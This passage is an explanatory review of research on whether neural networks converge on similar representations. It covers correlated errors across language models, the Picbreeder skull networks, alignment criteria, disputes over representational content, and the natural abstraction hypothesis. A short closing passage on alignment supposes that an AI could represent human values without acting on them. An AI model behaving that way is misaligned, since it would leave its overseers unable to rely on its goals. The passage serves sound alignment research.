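CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or about 81% of the questions. If they agree on 90%, their CAPA is about 0.46. The full version uses the probabilities each model gives to the options instead of only its top choice. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong options also raise it.

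Accurate models could also share more mistakes simply because they no longer miss easy questions. The questions they still miss include those with the most misleading wrong options and those with errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong for the same answer, so models converging on the truth would appear to share errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, partly corrected for this. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. Pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged about 0.17 for pairs whose free-form writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for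 pairs with the least similar. They measured this similarity by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's.

The correction can understate or overstate the similarity between models. If all the models learned a misconception from the same websites, the baseline counts it as a property of the question and hides it. The baseline also assumes that two models' mistakes fall on questions independently, so questions that are hard for every model can raise the score even when the models have nothing else in common.

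Newer studies have found shared errors in other kinds of task:

- **Estimating quantities.** *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, against 0.91 between two answers from the same model. Across four datasets, the correlation between different models ranged from 0.37 to 0.60. The answers were numbers, so there were no tempting options to choose from. Models of the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors, and an audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.
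- **Judging which of two responses is better.** *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The experiment could not identify the cause.
- **Colombian law.** According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

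Forecasting is a poor test, although the correlations are higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But two perfect forecasters who gave an event a 20% chance would have the same error if it happened, so the correlations partly reflect how surprising the events were.

Company effects on shared errors are small or absent, which suggests that the errors come mainly from what nearly all the models have in common, including web text, similar architectures and training methods, and the test questions. If companies' own methods were the main source, models from one company should agree far more than models from different ones. Text is a plausible source. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on text containing both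 right and wrong answers to the same problems. When the wrong answers followed no pattern, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, preferred the right answer 59% of the time, while smaller ones did no better than chance. The proposed explanation is that random errors are harder to compress than a correct rule. A false but consistent system would compress just as well, so models could converge on it too.

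Shared errors count against the argument only if the task is to answer questions correctly, because predicting human text includes predicting people's misconceptions. Shared errors also do not show that two models reach a mistake in the same way, because they are similarities only in output.

### One image drawn by two networks

Networks can also give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so the full picture shows the network's behaviour on all its inputs. Each neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture, so researchers can see every intermediate step.

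One network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and let them choose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next generation by changing the weights of the networks that generated the chosen pictures, and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no fixed target, but over many generations they arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' pictures are practically identical.

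The two networks' activations are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. This network has only 24 distinct activation patterns. The network trained by gradient descent has many more, and they form an irregular patchwork that doesn't become symmetric until the output.

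Kumar and colleagues then changed individual weights gradually and watched the pictures change. They did the same with two other Picbreeder images.

| Image | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink | The skull distorts and usually loses its symmetry |
| Butterfly | The shape changes but the wings stay symmetrical | The wings often stop matching |
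| Apple | One weight swings the stem without changing the rest | Changing the apple's size also changes its stem |

The researchers chose which of these changes to show, aiming to present both networks at their best while staying representative, and they published the full set. They also checked networks that used only ReLU units, which had the same disorder. To test whether the trained network's representation was tidy but rotated, so that its structure didn't line up with single neurons, they re-expressed the activations along their main directions of variation. This made them only slightly more orderly. Changing groups of weights in random directions still distorted the trained network's picture but produced sensible variations in the evolved one's.

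Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea, such as the skull's symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that properties that should be independent, such as the apple's size and its stem, affect each other. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large models too. In a related philosophical paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that deep networks often understand real regularities, but in locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles.

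The order of learning may explain the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull, and later generations built on it. Gradient descent instead optimized for the finished picture from the start. Evolution alone probably doesn't account for the tidy result. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who ran the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm.

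The skull is a clear case of a function that does not determine its implementation. Clock and pizza networks had already shown that a change of architecture can change how a network does addition, but the skull networks have the same layers and differ in how they reached the solution. That difference combines several factors, because the evolved network also grew from a small one and the people who selected it liked orderly pictures.

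The case is much weaker evidence about capable systems, for three reasons. First, drawing one image is an easy task, with only 65,536 pixels and no new inputs to handle. By the contravariance principle, easy tasks should have many solutions, so the skull fits the principle but does not test its claim about hard tasks. Second, Yamins and Nayebi's theorems require networks without redundant parts, but the trained network has many more distinct patterns than the evolved one needed. Third, Kumar and colleagues call the domain a toy. They suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, and eventually very many, to see whether more examples would make it represent symmetry once.

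Their evidence that large models have the same problem is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but it could have used one method for both sums or separate methods that both worked, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone.

### What the experiments varied

The table combines these experiments with earlier ones that changed the same factors. Its last column lists combinations that the cited experiments did not cover.

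| Factor | Evidence that it matters | Combinations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | It affected the consistency of similarity more than architecture or size did, in both ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (Ciernik and colleagues) | All three objectives on the same images; different objectives for language models |
| Training data | Changing from ImageNet to Places365 changed the consistency of similarity in four architectures (Ciernik and colleagues) | The same change with Transformers; language models trained on texts with no common sources |
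| Information that two kinds of input share | Less shared information lowered the highest similarity reached (Tjandrasuwita and colleagues) | Large models trained from scratch on inputs with a controlled overlap |
| Architecture | It had little effect on the consistency of similarity, but an LSTM trained on the same text as a Transformer lacked a readable last digit (Fu and colleagues) | A new architecture and new data together, with the task unchanged |
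| Training method | Open-ended selection and gradient descent gave different internals for one image (Kumar and colleagues) | The same comparison on a hard task; gradient descent without a fixed target |
| Difficulty of the task | Accurate models were more alike on most single-subject datasets than on ImageNet (Ciernik and colleagues) | One network design trained on a series of harder and harder tasks |

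## How far convergence supports the claim that the task fixes the solution

The argument from convergence generalizes from similarities between existing networks to every capable system, including ones nobody has built. Changing the objective, the data or the training method can change a network's representations even when the task stays the same, so the task is at most part of the explanation. How large a part depends on how much evidence each similarity provides, how closely two systems must match to count as the same, and what "task" covers.

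### Ten similar models may be one trial

Suppose a new model is 1.5 times as likely to resemble earlier ones if the task fixes the solution as it is if the task doesn't. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly a resemblance favours the claim that the task fixes the solution. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so if ten independent models all resembled the earlier ones, the combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Someone who started out 50% confident in the claim would end up about 98% confident.

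Now suppose a single shared cause, such as the same web text, explains all ten resemblances. Once the first model is found to be similar, the other nine will almost certainly be similar under either hypothesis, so they add almost no evidence. The likelihood ratio stays near 1.5, and someone who started undecided ends up about 60% confident. If the ten models came from three unrelated sources, the ratio would be 1.5³, or about 3.4.

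One test can provide more evidence than many ordinary ones if a positive result would be hard to explain without the hypothesis. For example, a model trained on unrelated data might have a 0.9 probability of resembling the others if the task fixes the solution, and a 0.1 probability if it doesn't. Observing the resemblance would then give a likelihood ratio of 9, which would take more than five independent models of the ordinary kind to match. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured such probabilities for real networks.

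In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have sampled only a narrow range of possible systems, trained on human-made data with a few architectures and objectives. They hypothesize that systems become similar to the extent that their senses, surroundings, goals and resources overlap, and that most networks have a human-centred Umwelt. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it.

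*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) adds a baseline for the similarity that comes from shared architecture, using language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones were, so a high similarity score doesn't show that training made the models alike. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. If hard problems made the models alike by leaving few good solutions, the models should have solved the problems on which they were most similar.

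The paper attributes the convergence that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. The untrained baseline alone doesn't establish this, because trained and untrained networks may resemble one another for different reasons. The paper also measures similarity with CKA, which can be inflated by network width, so some of the untrained models' similarity may be due to chance.

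The strongest reply to the objection that shared designs cause the convergence is that the task may have led engineers to those designs. Engineers tried many designs and kept the ones that worked, so the popularity of Transformers is partly evidence about what the task requires. But engineers also kept designs that ran well on existing chips, and nobody knows how much each reason contributed.

Evolution provides examples of convergence in systems that no engineer designed. Bosch and colleagues note that photoreceptors evolved independently several times. They take this to show that systems can reach similar solutions when a few deep constraints overlap, even if no single solution is best for all of them. Comparisons between networks and brains are also useful because no engineer designed the brain, but they mostly support similarity in broad layout.

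### How fine a comparison the claim needs

Whether two networks count as having the same solution depends on how detailed the comparison is. Any two networks that have learned clock addition give the same sums for the same pairs of numbers, but their weights will almost never match. The claim that the task fixes the solution therefore means little without a specified level of detail.

Shi and colleagues define an alignment criterion by specifying which relation between inputs to compare, how much error to tolerate, how many inputs to use and how to choose the layers. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. Not all criteria can be ranked this way. For example, neither an input's neighbours nor the minimum spanning tree determines the other, so two networks can pass one of these tests and fail the other. There may therefore be no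 answer to which of two pairs of networks is "more similar".

The Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest agreement in this ordering, that networks share all distances, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. Gröger and colleagues regard earlier reports of convergence as compatible with their results, because the Platonic hypothesis implies their weaker Aristotelian one. But evidence for the weaker hypothesis supports the stronger one only modestly, because many pairs of networks could agree on neighbours and disagree on distances.

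Shi and colleagues also define agreement as reliable when two independently trained networks pass the criterion with at least some chosen probability, such as 95%. This suggests a precise version of the claim, in which the task fixes the solution, by a given criterion, if agreement stays reliable whatever researchers change apart from the task. Reliable agreement between random seeds would meet only a small part of this condition. A single family of changes under which agreement remained unreliable would refute the claim for that criterion.

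The criterion need not be arbitrary. Freeborn, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls a pattern real if some finite description is shorter than a full list of the data and supports predictions clearly better than chance. By this standard, "both networks solve the task" is too coarse to predict anything about their internals, and a full list of one network's weights is too detailed to help with another network. "The network combines waves of several frequencies" does better, because a researcher can use it to work out what to remove from a new network to ruin its accuracy.

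A fair test also requires researchers to choose the description before they see the networks. Otherwise they can loosen it until every network fits, as McCracken and colleagues partly did when exact cosets failed to cover all their networks. Loosening a hypothesis is normal in science, but the networks that prompted the change can't also be used to confirm the new version.

### What counts as the task

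If the task includes the data distribution, "task-determined" partly means "data-determined", and the claim about unbuilt systems covers only those that learn from nearly the same data. The claim is still substantial, because networks trained on identical data can differ internally, as the two skull networks did.

Bosch and colleagues give examples of differences that the narrower scope leaves out. Bees see ultraviolet light, which carries information about flowers that people can't see. A network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours pick up different features of images, but neither has a better model of the world. They argue that if universality were true, and all capable systems converged on one best representation, the remaining differences should be noise or incomplete learning. But they cite evidence that the differences are systematic, such as a match between species'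 evolutionary relationships and the functional connections in their brains.

A defender can reply that these systems are specialised, and that Huh and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks well. Bosch and colleagues lean towards the view that a bee with more data and a larger brain still wouldn't have human representations, but they don't present this as a finding.

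Margot Stakenborg considers a related defence in *An Ontology of Representations*. Perhaps networks fail to converge only because each dataset is narrow, and a capable system trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together would reach the common representation. Stakenborg gives two answers:

- People built the instruments and chose what to measure, so even all the data combined would show the world only as people measure it.
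- Physical theories for different scales often don't join smoothly. Ray optics, for example, predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus, and wave optics needs special approximations to describe the patterns there. A system trained on data from every scale might therefore end up with a patchwork of representations instead of a single one.

The point about instruments limits the scope of the claim, but systems that use human measurements may still converge. The point about physics is a weaker objection to convergence, because two systems could learn the same patchwork. It counts against a single unified representation, which the claim about tasks doesn't require.

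### Explanations that don't need convergence

An explanation at Marr's computational level can be correct even if no two systems represent anything alike. The rules of clock arithmetic explain why every successful network gives 2 as the answer to 8 + 6, whether it uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or one that nobody has decoded. Differences between such networks count against the stronger, algorithmic claim that the problem also fixes the representations and the steps, but they don't refute the computational explanation. Evidence of convergence can support the stronger claim.

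Some explanations derive the representation from the problem. Bosch and colleagues give the example of neurons that detect edges at particular angles, which people, mice and several kinds of model all have. The standard explanation is that these detectors are the best way to break up natural images with limited energy. Stakenborg compares this agreement to calculators all giving the same value for pi. Such a derivation is better evidence than similarity alone, because it identifies the solution without reference to the networks and explains why alternatives do worse.

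However, the energy limit in this derivation is a fact about the system. A defender can count it as part of the problem, but then a machine with abundant energy has a different problem, which the explanation doesn't cover. No comparable derivation exists for a dog detector, and Stakenborg thinks training data, architecture and the specific task probably do more to shape such high-level features.

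### Similar geometry, different content

Even a perfect match between two networks' distances would not determine what their representations are about. Several papers from 2026 use this point to dispute the inference from convergence to a single underlying reality.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, begin with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the system has made no mistake about the horse. Something besides correlation must therefore make the state represent dogs. Landau and Keren argue that it is the state's function, drawing on Nicholas Shea's theory that a state's content depends on how it helps the system succeed. On this theory, learning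 can supply the function, so artificial systems can have representations without having evolved.

Similarity scores can't determine content in this sense, because they measure only which inputs produce similar activations. For example, Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks could both sort the same images into the same ten groups, so their geometry could have matched perfectly, although one represented colour and the other shape. Testing them on images with mismatched digits and backgrounds would reveal the difference. Experiments can therefore partly answer questions about content, and Landau and Keren recommend studying what each representation does within the network.

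They are less convincing when they suggest that the chance similarity Gröger and colleagues found is a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. The colour and shape networks could get a perfect score even after calibration, so removing chance similarity doesn't solve the disjunction problem.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that representations learned from text, images, sound and brain recordings share a structure. They separate this from four further claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

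- The shared structure is growing.
- It represents the world accurately.
- Its accuracy is increasing.
- It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

All four claims depend on a shared structure, but its existence doesn't establish any of them. Similarity scores can give direct evidence only about whether the structure exists and whether it is growing.

Ramidi and Scharp reject the claim about fundamental reality. "Dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters, although there are no dragons. Words can also describe how people experience the world, as when lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to one that has been in warm water. They think representations converge because things occur together in human experience, and people then produce texts and images with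 the same patterns.

*Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics behind the Platonic hypothesis is purely relational and doesn't require belief in an ideal reality. The mathematics compares networks by their tables of inner products, and the endpoint it identifies is a statistic of which things occur together. The paper's alternative comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances. On this view, vision and language are linked because people use both in the same physical world, and the shared geometry is a snapshot of practices that keep changing.

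Huh and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote, where they allow that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. The joint distribution of these variables is then itself the "platonic reality", and dragons are no problem, because stories and pictures of them are observations too. Landau and Keren accept that this modest reading is possible. But they note that Huh and colleagues also link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth, which suggests the stronger reading.

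A defender can add that the disjunction problem applies equally to human brains. The problem shows that geometry doesn't fix content, but it gives no reason to think that two similar systems actually differ in content.

The task could fix the solution even if all these objections are correct. It might determine how any capable system represents the patterns in human records, whether or not those patterns are fundamental to reality. The objections matter more for systems that learn from something other than human records, because on the relational reading a different practice would produce a different structure.

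### Transferring findings between models

Researchers hope that understanding the inside of one model will help them understand others. A catalogue of one model's features applies to another only if both have the same individual features, and an explanation of how one model reaches its answers applies to another only if both use the same algorithm. Showing that two models treat the same inputs as similar would establish neither. The evidence for shared features and algorithms is also weaker, since only a small share of neurons match even between separately trained copies of one model.

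According to *Convergence Without Understanding*, similarity between language models is concentrated in the layers that process the input and doesn't extend to the computations that turn it into an answer. If so, a method for identifying what a model encodes about its input may transfer to other models more easily than an explanation of how it produces its answer. Stakenborg similarly distinguishes general patterns, such as the existence of circuits, which may recur widely, from specific features learned from human data. For now, findings from one model are most useful as hypotheses to test on others.

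### Learning about the world from text alone

Huh and colleagues infer that language models could have "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without receiving paired images and text. Paired examples would then mainly reduce the amount of training data needed. They compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by vision alone. Their hypothesis predicts that the person couldn't do so at once but would soon learn to link the new images to shapes known by touch. They cite evidence that children who gain sight learn this quickly.

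This inference holds only if text provides the same information as images. Without paired examples, the geometry of the representations must also be distinctive enough that only one way of matching words to images fits.

Ramidi and Scharp apply the idea to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, but it has never encountered the coconuts they mention. Ramidi and Scharp reply that if the octopus had a camera, it could search for a transformation that lined up its images with the islanders' words. But this gives the octopus images as well as text, which concedes part of the original point.

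They also describe two results that suggest such a search could work for broad categories. Schnaus and colleagues matched images to the ten CIFAR-10 classes without any known pairs, with 51.1% accuracy against 10% by chance. Aho and colleagues modelled early word learning with a learner that had to match two new words to two new images. It chose correctly between the two possible matchings about 80% of the time when it already knew about 21 concepts, and about 90% when it knew 83. Among millions of images, however, vision and language models share few nearest neighbours, so the evidence for fine visual detail is much weaker.

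### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some AI safety researchers hope that AI systems will develop concepts similar to human ones. The best-known version of this idea is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth starts from the observation that a short summary of a physical system often contains everything relevant to predicting distant things. He divides the hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems have such summaries, people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and a wide variety of minds learn approximately the same ones.

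Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one system's concepts must be translatable into another's. They begin with a difficulty associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that two models can make the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice explains them with a hidden variable *A*, and Bob with a hidden variable *B*. The theorem uses two conditions:

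- **Mediation:** once the hidden variable is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. Both *A* and *B* must satisfy this.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the hidden variable, so *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Only *A* must satisfy this.

If both conditions hold, then *A* = *g*(*B*) for some function *g*, so Alice's variable can be worked out from Bob's. This is because *B* must contain everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, which includes *A*, since each observation reveals it.

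Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use the raw observation *X*₁ as his hidden variable, because once he knows *X*₁, *X*₂ adds no information about it. He could then work out *A* only if *X*₁ alone is enough to determine it, and the same argument applies to *X*₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. The temperature can be determined from either region, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other. The exact bias of a coin fits less well. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias satisfies mediation, but one batch typically determines it only to within one or two percentage points. If Bob remembers only the first batch, he can't recover Alice's exact value, though he can tell which side the coin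 favours unless it is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

The theorem guarantees only that the same information is available in both systems. The function *g* may be too complicated for any simple classifier to compute, and the two systems may have different geometry, features and algorithms. The theorem also requires that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into observations, and that a suitable variable exists, which isn't true of every set of observations.

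Stakenborg accepts the mathematics but doubts that such variables generally exist in reality. Even in thermodynamics, physicists have to choose how to divide a continuous range of microscopic states before they can count them, and different divisions give different values for entropy. This objection concerns the assumption that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way. But to show that AI systems will diverge from people, one would have to show that capable learners would choose different divisions, not just that they could.

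Wentworth and Lorell cite several signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, researchers find human-interpretable structure in neural networks, and Huh and colleagues found similarities between models. The evidence from networks is not independent of human concepts, because most of these models learned from human text and photographs. Human concepts would appear in them whether or not those concepts reflect natural structure. Freeborn argues that what networks learn often doesn't match the natural variables of the domain, even when it tracks real regularities. This counts against the hypothesis at the level of individual features, but a system could still contain the same information in a disordered form.

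In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth hopes researchers can use this work to find a good alignment target among an AI's internal concepts, then redirect the system's search process towards it. If the hypothesis is true, a human value might be among those concepts. Stakenborg warns that if AI concepts resemble ours only because the systems learn from human data, the resemblance could disappear when training changes. Even if the resemblance is reliable, researchers would still have to aim the system at the target, because a system can represent what people value without acting on it.
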